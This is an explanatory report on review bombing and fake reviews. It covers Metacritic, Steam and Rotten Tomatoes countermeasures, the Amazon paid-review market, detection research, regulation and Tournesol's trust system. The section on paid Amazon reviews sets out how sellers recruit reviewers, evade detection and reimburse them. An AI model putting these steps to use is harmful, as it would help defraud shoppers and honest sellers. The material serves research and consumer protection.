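Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, collected the 65,466 written reviews on the game's page on August 1, 2020. The larger count probably includes people who gave a score without writing anything. The researchers focused on the 51,120 English reviews, which averaged 5.0.

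| Score | English reviews | Share | Reviewers who had reviewed anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 18,892 | 37% | 21% |
| 2 to 4 | 7,110 | 14% | 27% |
| 5 to 7 | 2,941 | 6% | 32% |
| 8 or 9 | 5,059 | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 17,118 | 33% | 16% |

The first fifth of these reviews arrived in two days, while the last fifth took almost four weeks. Very low scores dominated the first four to six days. Tens came in more steadily and later outnumbered the low scores. Some people who gave a ten admitted that the game didn't deserve it and said they wanted to cancel out the bombers. About 39 percent of the English reviews contained words about ratings, critics or other reviewers, compared with 14 percent that contained political terms. This measure is rough, since a single word from a list was enough for a review to count, but Cantone and colleagues conclude that a second crowd had formed to fight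 the first.

Press reports described the attack as planned, and Cantone and colleagues think it was probably planned on 4chan or similar anonymous forums. They don't think a small group of trolls can explain the attack's size, because many of the hostile reviewers had used Metacritic before.

### How little a filter would have changed

Cantone and colleagues found signs of fakery, such as near-identical usernames or text, in only 1,722 of the English reviews. Those reviews averaged 4.02 and the rest 5.08, so deleting them would have raised the overall average by about 0.04. Metacritic may have removed the crudest fakes before the researchers collected the reviews, and the researchers could easily have missed well-made ones. Still, fake accounts would have to be far more common than this to explain the score.

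Rater reputation would have backfired. About 79 percent of the English reviewers had reviewed nothing else on Metacritic, and very few of them reviewed anything else in the following months. These newcomers gave the game 5.15 on average, while the experienced 21 percent gave it 4.63. Counting only experienced reviewers would therefore have lowered the score, because the game's defenders were even less likely than its attackers to have reviewed anything before.

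Calculating the score differently doesn't help much either. The median of the English scores is 4, a rating that only 4 percent of reviewers chose, and the average after removing every 0, 1 and 10 is 5.4. Both are well below 7, which Cantone and colleagues treat as a typical User Score. The damage also lasted, since the User Score was still 5.8 when *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024) reported it.

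### Firewatch and Valve's histograms

Steam, Valve's online store for PC games, has stronger protection against review bombing because only people who have a game in their account can review it. Reviewers either recommend the game or don't, and the Review Score is based on the share who do. In 2017 reviewers also had to play for 20 minutes, but they could then ask for a refund.

In September 2017 the YouTube star PewDiePie used a racist slur on a livestream. Campo Santo, the studio that made the game *Firewatch*, said it would use copyright claims to take down his videos of the game, and his supporters responded with negative reviews, according to GameSpot's *Valve Is Addressing Steam's "Review-Bombing" Problem, Here's How*. GamesBeat quoted a notice on the game's Steam store page that dated the "high volume of negative reviews" to September 11–16.

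Three days later Valve's Alden Kroll published an analysis of review bombs in general, which survives in AN4RCHID's forum thread *review bombing*. Valve compared the weekly ratio of positive to negative reviews before and after the attacks. The ratio usually recovered, sometimes completely, so people who bought the game afterwards were often as happy with it as earlier buyers. Valve called the bombs a "temporary distortion". Where the ratio stayed lower, Valve concluded that the grievance had affected later buyers too. Whether the developer had given in to the protesters made little difference.

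This is a sensible way to judge the protest, because it relies on the experience of people who mostly took no part in it. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter has the same advantage. But later buyers are self-selected. Someone who cares about the issue may read the angry reviews and not buy the game, so Steam never receives their opinion. The ratio can therefore recover even if the grievance was a good reason for some people to stay away.

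Kroll's post also explained why Valve had rejected other remedies. Removing the score would take away a summary that customers had asked for. Locking reviews during a surge, as stock exchanges halt trading, would stop players from posting their opinions. Using only very recent reviews would make every game's score fluctuate. Valve instead added a histogram of positive and negative reviews over the game's lifetime. A shopper can click on a spike, read a sample of reviews from that period and decide whether the complaint matters.

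The histogram helps only shoppers who look past the overall score. PC Gamer noted that the histogram was not exactly a solution, because Valve did not entirely see review bombing as something to eliminate.

### Cutting out the bad week

In March 2019 Valve began to exclude some periods of reviews from games' scores on Steam. Software detects unusual review activity on any Steam game, and a team at Valve investigates the cause. If the team decides that the reviews are about something unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game, it excludes that period from the score. The reviews stay readable, and users can choose to see the score with them included, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from overall game review scores*. Valve addressed 44 review bombs in 2019, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam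 last year* (2020) reported. One was on *Borderlands 2*, a seven-year-old game, by reviewers angry that its sequel would go on sale first at a rival store.

Suppose a game normally gets 1,000 reviews a week, 90 percent of them positive, and a protest adds 3,000 negative ones in one week. The game's score over four weeks drops from 90 to 51 percent. Removing the protest week restores the score to 90 percent but also excludes 1,000 ordinary reviews. Valve accepts this loss because its staff cannot read every review, as it explained in PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs*.

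Leaving out that week's reviews does little harm as long as ordinary buyers felt the same that week as in other weeks. If the developer also released a faulty update that week, the first warnings about it would disappear from the score along with the protest. An unscrupulous developer might therefore welcome an unrelated scandal that hid complaints about the update. Attackers could also avoid a spike by spreading the 3,000 reviews over several months, though few angry crowds are patient enough to do this.

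### Waiting periods and verified tickets

A few weeks after the release of *The Last of Us Part II*, Metacritic responded to review bombing by closing user reviews for the first 36 hours after a game's release. In GameSpot's *Metacritic Will Delay User Reviews For Games*, a spokesperson said the delay would "ensure our gamers have time to play these games before writing their reviews." The company told GamesIndustry.biz that no particular game had prompted the change. The wait had grown to at least 48 hours by the time of *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*, which reports that Metacritic now also removes many of the reviews.

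A delay stops people who lose interest before reviews open and gives genuine players a chance to be among the first to review, but it doesn't verify that reviewers have played the game. In the 2020 case it would have held back most of the first 10,000 English reviews, but the very negative ones kept coming for days, and anyone who had been angry since April could have waited until Sunday. Metacritic also limited the original rule to games, and users later review-bombed the television version of *The Last of Us* over a gay storyline in its third episode.

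The film site Rotten Tomatoes had a simpler version of the problem, because people could rate films before release. Trolls did this to *Captain Marvel* in 2019, according to AP's *Rotten Tomatoes to link audience ratings to ticket purchases*. That May the site began marking ratings as verified when it could confirm a ticket purchase through Fandango, the ticket seller that owns it. It showed visitors the verified score first, with all ratings a click away. According to its May 2026 description, the site still does this for films whose tickets it can check and uses all ratings for everything else.

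Requiring a ticket excludes people who have not paid and puts a price on every extra vote. At $12 a ticket, adding 5,000 hostile ratings would cost $60,000. But the requirement also excludes honest viewers who bought tickets from sellers the site cannot verify. Rotten Tomatoes expected three large cinema chains to help verify tickets by the end of 2019, but when it announced its "Verified Hot" badge years later, it still defined a verified rating by a Fandango purchase.

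Ticket buyers also tend to be people who expected to like the film. Kroll noticed a similar effect in games, whose scores usually fall over time because the most confident customers buy first. A verified score shows whether the people who chose a film enjoyed it, which helps people with similar tastes but can make a divisive film look universally liked.

The main weakness of a ticket check is that it doesn't stop protesters who bought a ticket. Steam has always had an equivalent check, and *Firewatch* was review bombed anyway.

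### Two protests over one game

*Slay the Spire 2*, a card game by the small studio Mega Crit, came out on Steam in March 2026 and sold millions of copies within weeks. It then faced both kinds of protest.

The first was over a test version in which Mega Crit weakened several cards, including one that let players swap an unwanted card for a new one at no cost. Players posted more than 9,000 negative reviews in less than a day, according to PC Gamer's *Slay the Spire 2 players leave over 9,000 negative Steam reviews*. Most of the reviewers had a concrete complaint about how the game played. But players had to opt into the test version, so the changes had not yet affected the game a new customer would get.

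The second protest followed in May, when players noticed Anita Sarkeesian's name in the credits. Sarkeesian, a consultant on the game, is a critic of how games portray women and was a main target of Gamergate, a harassment campaign of the mid-2010s that presented itself as a movement for ethics in games journalism. *Slay the Spire 2 sta subendo l'ennesimo bombardamento di recensioni negative*, an article on the Italian site Multiplayer.it, described players with hundreds of hours in the game who had praised it and now reversed their reviews. Many could not point to anything she had changed. The game was sold only for PC, where the 2024 study of Metacritic had described political review bombing as absent.

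These players had paid, had played far longer than any waiting period would require, and were using their own long-standing accounts. They would have passed any check on identity or purchase. A platform could distinguish them from other dissatisfied customers only by judging the content of their complaints.

That judgment is hard to apply to a whole period, because the protests overlapped. *Steam Best-Selling Game Review Bombed by PC Gamers* (2026) reported that 65 percent of the 51,859 reviews from the previous 30 days were negative, and attributed them to both the updates and Sarkeesian. Valve's reaction was not yet known. Excluding the period would also exclude the complaints about the updates, while keeping it would show shoppers a "Mostly Negative" rating partly because of Sarkeesian's name in the credits.

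### Who decides what is off-topic

Shoppers want a game's score to reflect an update that makes it crash, because the crash will happen to them too. A developer's political views don't change how the game plays, though a shopper may reasonably care who gets the money. Kroll conceded in 2017 that some grievances from outside a game are "real reasons why a player may be unhappy with their purchase."

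Many protests are hard to classify as on-topic or off-topic. Valve classed complaints about digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts copying, and about changes to license agreements as off-topic. PC Gamer reported Valve's argument that the general Steam user doesn't care much about these issues, and that those who do are willing to look further before buying. HotHardware's *Steam Under Fire As Game Devs Report Rising Hate Speech*, from February 2026, lists both unneeded DRM and broken updates as justifying a wave of negative reviews. Copy protection can also slow a game down or stop it from running offline, so the disagreement is about which buyers the score should serve.

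Valve uses a narrower test when a developer reports a single review. The review is "off-topic" only if it has nothing to do with the product or the service, such as a review of a strategy game that talks about ice cream. Steam's moderators or Valve's staff decide. A complaint about DRM would be on-topic under this test, but it would still drop out of the score if thousands of people made it in the same week.

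Whether a complaint is relevant can also depend on the customer. The forum thread with Kroll's post lists a 2017 campaign by Chinese players who wanted *Nier: Automata* translated, and another by customers angry about higher prices for *Crusader Kings II* in some regions. A missing Chinese translation is decisive for someone who reads only Chinese but irrelevant to an English speaker, so a single score can't be right for both.

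Valve has good reason to avoid political judgments, and it mostly does. According to HotHardware, Valve told developers who had reported abusive reviews that it doesn't moderate reviews for accuracy. The article also describes Steam groups that exist to attack games over their makers' identity or politics. But leaving abusive reviews in the score is also a decision, and small studios bear most of the consequences.

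Cantone and colleagues argue that suppression should not be the main response to review bombing. Once the press has covered a review bombing, removing the reviews cannot repair the site's reputation, and acting early looks like taking sides. Bombers can also adapt. In the later phases of the 2020 campaign, a larger share of the lowest scores came with purely technical complaints, which may mean that some reviewers had learned to leave out the politics.

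They propose two alternatives. A site could collect ratings before release and keep them separate from later ratings, which would make a bias against an unreleased product visible. This would also expose unreleased titles again to the brigading that Rotten Tomatoes tried to prevent by closing comments before release. A site could also use a jury of experienced users, whose verdicts on other people's reviews would determine how much each review counts. The site would choose which reviews each juror sees. Like X's population sample, this would make it hard for a group to concentrate its votes on one target. It would not make the jurors neutral. Experienced Metacritic users, for example, gave *The Last of Us Part II* lower scores than newcomers did.

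### What bridging could add

Bridging looks attractive here because it could distinguish a broken update, which should annoy all buyers, from a political protest, which should come from one camp. Suppose a game's buyers form two equal camps, with viewpoint scores of −0.5 and +0.5, and 90 percent of each camp recommend the game. A bad update cuts approval to 40 percent in both camps, while a political protest cuts it to 40 percent in only one.

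The plain average approval is 40 percent after the update and 65 percent after the protest. Fitting a line through the two camps' approval rates, as the Community Notes model would without its penalties, gives the same figures at position zero, so bridging would not restore the 90 percent. The crude rule of taking the less favorable camp's approval would do worse, giving 40 percent in both cases.

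Bridging does help against turnout. If the protesting camp posts three times as many reviews as the other, the average falls to 52.5 percent, but the line still passes through 65 at position zero. The slope is flat after the bad update and steep after the protest, so a store could use a steep slope to warn shoppers that buyers disagree along some existing divide, without deciding who is right.

Bridging-based ranking requires knowing which camp each reviewer belongs to, but most people who reviewed *The Last of Us Part II* in English had no other reviews from which an algorithm could infer this. Even with plenty of data, game reviewers would probably divide mainly by taste, as film reviewers do. Political divisions might not appear in reviews until a protest began, which would be too late to establish anyone's position.

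Bridging also works poorly for matters of taste. Fans of a demanding strategy game may love it while everyone else who tries it gives up, and a score that rewarded agreement between the two groups would mislead the fans. A shop does better to match games to each customer's taste, as film services do. Kroll's post mentioned plans for personalized scores that would predict how happy each customer would be with a game, based on games they had enjoyed. Such a score would give little weight to a protest by people whose tastes differ from the customer's, but it would not protect against protesters with the same tastes.

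Bridging fits individual complaints better, since a statement like "the update deletes saved games" can be true or false for everyone. Steam lets users vote on whether a review is helpful. Eleven million people had used the feature when TechSpot's *Valve still trying to stop Steam user review manipulation* described how users with a grudge were abusing it. Prima Games' *Steam will now be weighting review ‘helpfulness’ ratings* reports that Valve responded by weighting the votes, a limited form of rater reputation. A store could go further and highlight complaints that buyers with different histories agree are helpful.

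The March protest over *Slay the Spire 2* suggests that bridging-based ranking would disadvantage the players with the fewest other places to complain. Reviews in English were still 96 percent positive, while about 31,000 reviews in Simplified Chinese were 63 percent positive. PC Gamer explained that China blocks Steam's discussion forums and the chat service Discord, where Mega Crit collects feedback, so a review was one of the few ways for Chinese players to get the studio's attention. People who write in different languages seldom vote on each other's reviews, so a bridging algorithm would have found hardly any agreement between the two groups and would have discounted the Chinese players' complaint, even though it was about the game itself.

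## Paid reviews on Amazon and other shops

A purchase check keeps out people who never bought the product, but sellers can get around it. On Amazon, they recruit shoppers to buy a product and give it five stars, then reimburse them. The reviews come from real people and carry Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label. Unlike the players who review bombed *Firewatch*, these reviewers share no cause, and most of them never meet, but they still form a brigade because the seller coordinates their ratings to raise a score.

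### How a seller gets five stars

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) documents this trade in 2019 and 2020. Sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching the site for "Amazon Review". Between late March and early October 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups a day. The average group had 16,000 members and received 568 requests for reviews a day, though many sellers and reviewers belonged to several groups. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but new ones soon appeared.

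A typical deal went like this:

1. The seller posted a picture of the product with a phrase such as "need reviews", and an interested member replied by private message.
2. The seller sent search words instead of a link, to avoid alerting Amazon's detection software.
3. The reviewer found the product, bought it at full price and, at the seller's request, waited about ten days before posting a review.
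4. Once the five-star review appeared, the seller refunded the price through PayPal, usually along with the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15 percent of products the seller added a commission, which averaged $6.24.

Sellers accepted only reviewers in the United States who had reviewed products before, and encouraged them to write long reviews with photos. Many reviewers never used the product or even opened the box. The researchers distinguish these deals from incentivized reviews, in which a shopper gets a free or discounted product, can give any rating and normally discloses the arrangement. Amazon has run such programs itself.

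### What the reviews did for sales

Research assistants picked posts from the groups more or less at random between October 2019 and June 2020 and used the sellers' search words to find the products on Amazon. The researchers tracked the reviews, prices, advertising and sales of the resulting sample of about 1,500 products, along with the reviews of 2,714 competing products.

After a seller began recruiting paid reviewers, the product's weekly average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to roughly 20, and the product moved up in Amazon's search results. Ratings started to fall after two weeks, but the better search position lasted for at least two months after recruiting stopped.

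The higher number of reviews may have mattered more than the higher average rating. The average product already had 4.4 stars when its seller first posted, and ten five-star reviews would raise the rating of a product with 45 reviews, the median in the sample, only from 4.4 to 4.5.

Many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising during a campaign, so their sales might have risen anyway. To help separate these effects, He and colleagues used 74 products that happened to start recruiting reviewers around mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The review counts of these products hardly grew. The researchers compared them with products that had recruited at other times, matched on age, ratings and number of reviews.

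Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best seller. The unlucky products' rank number rose by about 22 percent, meaning they sold less, as one would expect if sellers turn to fake reviews when sales are falling. The other products' rank number fell by about 16 percent. The paper gives the effect of the reviews as 45.5 percent, but its regression coefficient of −0.375, on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to a 31 percent drop in rank number, and only the 31 percent figure is consistent with the changes in the two groups.

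The comparison depends on 74 products, and the deletions coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected some products more than others. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the deletions had happened four weeks earlier or later. The difference between the groups disappeared both times, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation.

Once the campaigns ended, sales fell and ratings dropped below where they had started. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 percent. Two months later, more than one in five ratings of the newest products were one-star. These results suggest that fake reviews don't usually work like advertising that helps good new products get noticed, as some economists had argued they might. If they did, ratings should have held up, especially for new products. Some buyers may have given one star to correct an inflated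 score, but that also suggests the product had disappointed them.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited reviewers, compared with 23 percent on competing products. But half of the deleted reviews had stayed up for at least 53 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. By the time Amazon acted, most sellers had already made the extra sales. The "verified purchase" label did not help identify the fakes, since 98 percent of the deleted reviews had it, as did 96 percent of the rest.

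### What a review costs and what it earns

The seller gets most of the purchase price back from Amazon, so a paid review costs less than it seems to. He and colleagues give the cost as

*cost of one review = production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's commission) + any cash payment*

The researchers use an average sales tax of 6.56 percent, a PayPal fee of 2.9 percent and an Amazon commission of 8 percent, or 15 percent in some categories. On a $25 product without a cash payment, the three percentages come to $4.37. On an ordinary sale, the seller earns $25 minus Amazon's $2 commission and the production cost. Dividing the cost of a review by this profit gives the number of extra sales needed to cover that cost. The table shows the researchers' two examples and a third product that costs $5 to make.

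| Production cost of a $25 product | Cost of one review | Profit on an ordinary sale | Extra sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $24.37 | $3 | 8.1 |
| $15 | $19.37 | $8 | 2.4 |
| $5 | $9.37 | $18 | 0.5 |

The cheaper a product is to make, the more its seller gains from fake reviews. If two products sell at the same price but one is cheaper to make because it is worse, the seller of the worse one needs fewer extra sales to cover the cost of a fake review. According to He and colleagues, cheap imports often have such large markups that one extra sale is roughly enough.

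The sales figures suggest that margins matter a lot. Ten reviews of the $15 product cost about $194, which takes 24 extra sales to recover. At the typical increase of four units a week, that would take six weeks if ordinary customers bought all the extra units, but the reviewers bought some of them. The $5 product would recover its $94 in six sales. The formula also leaves out the risk of punishment and the damage from later one-star reviews.

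Ten paid reviews of the $15 product cost about six times as much as the estimated $30.50 for ten fake ratings on Community Notes. A purchase check therefore makes manipulation more expensive, but it raises the cost more for outsiders than for the seller. Someone who wanted a negative review of a rival's $25 product would pay the full price, the tax and the PayPal fee, about $27 in total, and the rival would keep the profit. Any sales the rival lost would also be spread over all of its competitors. The sellers that He and colleagues observed bought only positive reviews.

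### Who buys reviews, and when

Earlier researchers had to infer who was cheating. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas (2016) treated reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as a stand-in for fake ones. According to a summary by He and colleagues, suspicious reviews were more common for businesses with low ratings, independent restaurants and restaurants with more close competitors.

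Like the Yelp businesses, almost none of the Amazon sellers had a well-known brand, and reviews matter more to a business that customers have never heard of. But the Amazon sellers' products had good ratings. They averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for other products in the same search results, although earlier campaigns may have inflated their average. Sales had usually been falling for several weeks before a campaign. The products were also newer than their competitors, with a median age of about five months compared with 15, but sellers began recruiting reviewers in the first month for only 94 of the 1,500 products.

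The two studies may also cover different fake reviews. Yelp's filter was less likely to remove long reviews, while the reviews Amazon deleted were longer than average. A study that relies on a platform's filter to identify fakes will miss any that got past it.

### Products that share reviewers

If each review looks genuine, investigators can examine the pattern of who reviewed what. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) builds a network of the roughly 1,500 products from the Facebook groups and the 2,714 competitors, linking two products if the same person has reviewed both.

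Ordinary products draw their reviewers from millions of customers, but sellers who buy reviews recruit from the same few groups. Suppose that 50 people, chosen at random from 6.1 million reviewers, review each of two products. The chance that anyone reviews both is about 1 in 2,400. If both sellers recruit their 50 reviewers from one group of 16,000 members, the chance is about 1 in 7. Real customers don't choose at random, so ordinary products share more reviewers than this, but the difference is still large enough to help detect paid reviews.

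One of the most informative measures was the clustering coefficient, which counts how many pairs of the products linked to a given product are also linked to each other. The researchers trained a statistical model on 80 percent of the products and tested it on the rest, using different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Review buyers caught | Competitors correctly cleared | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
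| Shared reviewers | 79.7% | 83.9% | 82.1% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 74.8% | 85.8% | 81.1% |
| Review text | 55.9% | 92.9% | 77.0% |
| Images | 34.3% | 79.2% | 59.9% |
| All of these | 83.2% | 88.1% | 86.0% |

Shared reviewers were only slightly better evidence than ratings and timing, so the stronger argument for using them is that they are harder to disguise. A seller can easily spread reviews over several weeks or ask for different wording. To avoid sharing reviewers with other buyers of fake reviews, the seller would have to find people outside the groups where willing reviewers gather.

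An error rate of 16 percent among innocent products would cause many false accusations. If 50 of a shop's 1,000 products have paid reviews, the network model catches 40 of them but also flags about 153 of the other 950, so only about one in five flagged products has paid reviews. The real error rate could be lower, because the comparison products were close competitors of products known to have paid reviews, and some may have had paid reviews that the researchers missed.

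Shops usually don't know in advance of any products with paid reviews. He and colleagues therefore sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups by their network measures and other data, without telling the software which products had paid reviews. Two groups containing 3.4 percent of the products included about 70 percent of those suspected of having paid reviews. But the researchers' own model identified the suspected products using some of the same measures, so this was not an independent test.

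X's correlated-rater detection, which looks for accounts that rate the same items, would work less well here. Two members of a group of 16,000 paid reviewers may have reviewed only one product in common, which is no more than any two honest reviewers of that product share. Evidence about a product builds up faster than evidence about a pair of reviewers, because each of the product's dozens of paid reviewers may link it to other sellers' products. The network method can still mislead, because some shoppers review nearly everything they buy and so create links between innocent products.

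Examining products also directs attention to the sellers, who make the profit. He and colleagues advise against automatic bans, partly because of the false accusations and partly because sellers might buy fake reviews for their rivals to get them banned. They recommend moving suspected products down in the search results instead, which would remove the reason for buying reviews.

### A good record for hire

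Rater reputation works only if a good record is hard to get, but sellers can pay reviewers who already have one. These reviewers built their histories as ordinary customers, and sellers specifically ask for accounts with such histories.

Suppose a mediocre product has 200 honest ratings that average 3.5 stars, and the shop gives new accounts a tenth of the weight of established ones. Fifty five-star ratings from new accounts would raise the average only to 3.54. Fifty from established accounts would raise it to 3.8 and cost the seller about $970, at $19.37 each. Reputation weighting therefore stops only sellers who don't recruit established reviewers.

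Shops are often most suspicious of new reviewers. He and colleagues think this is probably right in general, but their results suggest that some experienced reviewers post many fakes.

Resnick and Sami's influence limiter could make renting less attractive, because a rater loses influence whenever their rating misleads someone who later rates the same item. A paid five-star review would use up influence the reviewer had earned honestly, so the reviewer might ask for more than a refund. This would work only if enough disappointed buyers left their own ratings.

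Bridging would not solve the problem either. The people in these groups are ordinary shoppers with varied tastes, so they don't need to fake a voting history. Fifty of them giving five stars in exchange for refunds could easily look like agreement among people who usually disagree.

### The market since 2020

*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes how sellers still solicit five-star reviews through Facebook in return for free products or commissions. Specialized websites run similar operations with people or bots, and businesses also buy reviews on Google Maps.

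*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali et al., 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the scale of paid reviewing. Its method uses only public data and identified 92.2 percent of the reviewers whom the researchers had independently seen being recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that had appeared in the Facebook groups. In a collection of Amazon reviews from 2023, about one in eight verified five-star reviews, and nearly one in five of all five-star reviews, fell within patterns that strongly suggested recruitment. The share must be higher among unverified five-star reviews, so the purchase check probably keeps some fakes out. These figures can include honest reviews posted during a campaign, so they aren't a count of paid reviews.

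Much less is known about AI-written reviews. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against Rytr, which sold AI writing tools, including one for generating consumer reviews. The FTC settled the case but later reopened it on its own initiative and withdrew the settlement order, a step that the law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls exceptionally rare.

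AI probably lowers the cost of unverified reviews most, because writing is most of the work. For a verified review, the seller still has to pay for a purchase and find an account with a history. But AI could make text an even weaker clue. Text alone identified only 56 percent of review buyers in 2022. Hollenbeck explained in Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?* that the writers are paid to get past Amazon's filter, so they write "what seems like an authentic review". The network method should be less affected, because using AI to write the text should not change which accounts have reviewed which products.

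Amazon could run a network analysis on far better data than outsiders have, but its incentives are mixed. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, used a model of shoppers' choices to estimate how fake reviews affect the whole market. They found that fakes harm consumers, move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and eventually hurt the platform. But quietly removing fakes is the policy that costs the platform the most revenue in the short run, according to a summary in UCLA Anderson Review. Removal ends the inflated sales, and shoppers who don't know about it have no reason to trust the ratings more. The most profitable policy in the model is to convince the public that enforcement is strict while blocking only enough fakes to make this believable.

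### The law on fake reviews

The FTC finalized its Consumer Reviews Rule in August 2024, and it took effect that October. The rule forbids businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Companies* explains. The FTC took its first public step to enforce the rule on December 22, 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*.

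The maximum penalty is far larger than the profit from a purchased review. If a review of the $15 product brings in five extra sales, the seller makes $40 on them and spends $19.37, gaining about $21. At the maximum penalty, the FTC would have to punish only about one purchased review in 2,600 to wipe out that gain. But the FTC also has to reach the seller. In the 2019–2020 sample, about 70 percent of the products had sellers with US trademark records, and 84 percent of those products had sellers in China.

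Since April 2025, the United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews, undisclosed paid reviews, hiding negative reviews and misleading star ratings. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes off their platforms. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the consumer regulator, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Mondaq's *CMA Steps Up Enforcement On Fake And Misleading Reviews* reports that the CMA gave businesses three months to adjust, then checked more than 100 websites and found that over half might be breaking the rules.

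The duty on platforms matters because a shop can see which products share reviewers, while a regulator usually can't. Before the CMA had its new powers, it intervened with Amazon and Google, and both changed how they identify fake reviews, according to Reuters' *UK regulator investigates five companies for fake reviews and misleading ratings* (2026).

On March 27, 2026, the CMA opened five investigations, and most of them concern something other than bought reviews:

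- Autotrader, a car marketplace, and Feefo, which moderated its reviews, over whether one-star reviews were left out of its ratings (two linked cases)
- Just Eat, a food delivery company, over whether its system inflated some restaurants' and grocers' ratings
- Dignity, a funeral company, over whether it asked staff to write positive reviews
- Pasta Evangelists, a food company, over whether it offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews

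Only the Pasta Evangelists case resembles the Facebook trade. A discount on a future order costs less than a refund, and the company needs no broker because it already has its customers' contact details. Network analysis would probably not detect the scheme, since the reviewers would be the company's own customers, not members of a shared pool.

All five investigations were still open in October 2026, according to the CMA's Emma Cochrane in *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026). By then the CMA had settled seven of the eight pricing investigations it opened in November 2025, so it is using its new powers, but it has not yet fined anyone over reviews under the Act.

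Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon itself. According to Osborne, the Bureau's documents show it is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in letting fake reviews stay on its site. The Bureau has made no finding against the company. Osborne wants the law to make shops report and penalize fake reviews, and to make social media companies act against the groups where sellers recruit reviewers.

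## Tournesol: limiting how far one account can move a score

Paid reviewers get past purchase checks and reputation weights because their accounts are genuine. A platform can instead limit how much damage each account can do, on the assumption that some hostile ones will get in. Tournesol, a site where volunteers judge YouTube videos, takes this approach. Its researchers proved that the step that combines people's scores limits how far one account can move a video's score, however extreme that account's ratings are.

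Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, started Tournesol in 2021. One founder, Lê Nguyên Hoang, who also makes science videos, said in VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* that he had worried about recommendation algorithms and troll campaigns. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on data that anyone can tamper with. They set out to collect a secure public dataset of human judgments, first to recommend videos and eventually to help train language models and define goals for other AI systems.

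A Tournesol volunteer compares two videos by moving a slider to show which one should be recommended more widely, and by how much. Nine optional questions cover qualities such as reliability and clarity. Hoang and colleagues chose comparisons because star ratings mean different things to different people. A mathematics video with strict reviewers could be rated lower than a worse video on a subject with lenient reviewers.

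### Trust from email addresses and vouching

In *Solidago*, Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) describe the method Tournesol has used since September 2023. It first gives each account a trust score between 0 and 1. An account gets a score of 1 if its owner confirms an email address at a domain where accounts would be hard to mass-produce, such as the World Health Organization's who.int. A Gmail address earns no trust. Hoang and colleagues admitted in 2021 that this check doesn't rule out fake accounts and excludes most potential contributors.

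Members can therefore vouch for one another. Someone who vouches for *k* people passes each of them a share of their own trust:

*trust received = 0.8 × voucher's trust / (5 + k)*

A verified member who vouches for one friend gives that friend a share of 0.13. Vouching for a second person lowers the first friend's share only to 0.11. Without the 5 in the formula, the share would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and people would hesitate to vouch for anyone new.

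The formula also limits what an attacker gains from fake accounts. If a verified attacker creates 100 accounts, vouches for all of them and has them all vouch for each other, the accounts together receive about 3.2 units of trust. More accounts would raise the total, but never above 4. Hoang and colleagues prove that one person's vouches can add at most four times that person's own trust to the whole network. Unlike the limit in the pipe example, this one applies to the fake accounts' combined weight.

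If a verified member vouches for a stranger who turns out to be an attacker, the stranger gets 0.13 in trust and can raise the total to about 0.67 by adding fake accounts.

Tournesol also lets accounts with no trust vote, because its users asked for this. On each video, the extra weight for accounts with little or no trust can total at most 2 plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who rated it. If ten fully trusted people and fifty unknown accounts rate a video, the fifty share a weight of 3, or 0.06 each, and five thousand unknown accounts would share the same 3. Tournesol halves the weight of ratings that people keep private. Privacy protects someone who praises a video criticizing their employer, but outsiders can't check private ratings for signs of manipulation.

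### From comparisons to scores

The next step turns each person's comparisons into scores for the videos they compared. It uses a generalized version of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to score items from pairwise comparisons, and fits the scores whose differences best explain the slider positions. On a slider that runs from −10 to 10, a score difference of 1 predicts a position of about 3, a difference of 3 predicts about 7, and a difference of 10 predicts 9. A mild penalty on large scores keeps a single comparison from producing an extreme result. Changing a comparison in a video's favor can never lower that person's score for it.

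The model also estimates how uncertain each score is. Someone who has compared a video only once usually has a very uncertain score for it, so they have little influence unless the combined score is far from their own.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

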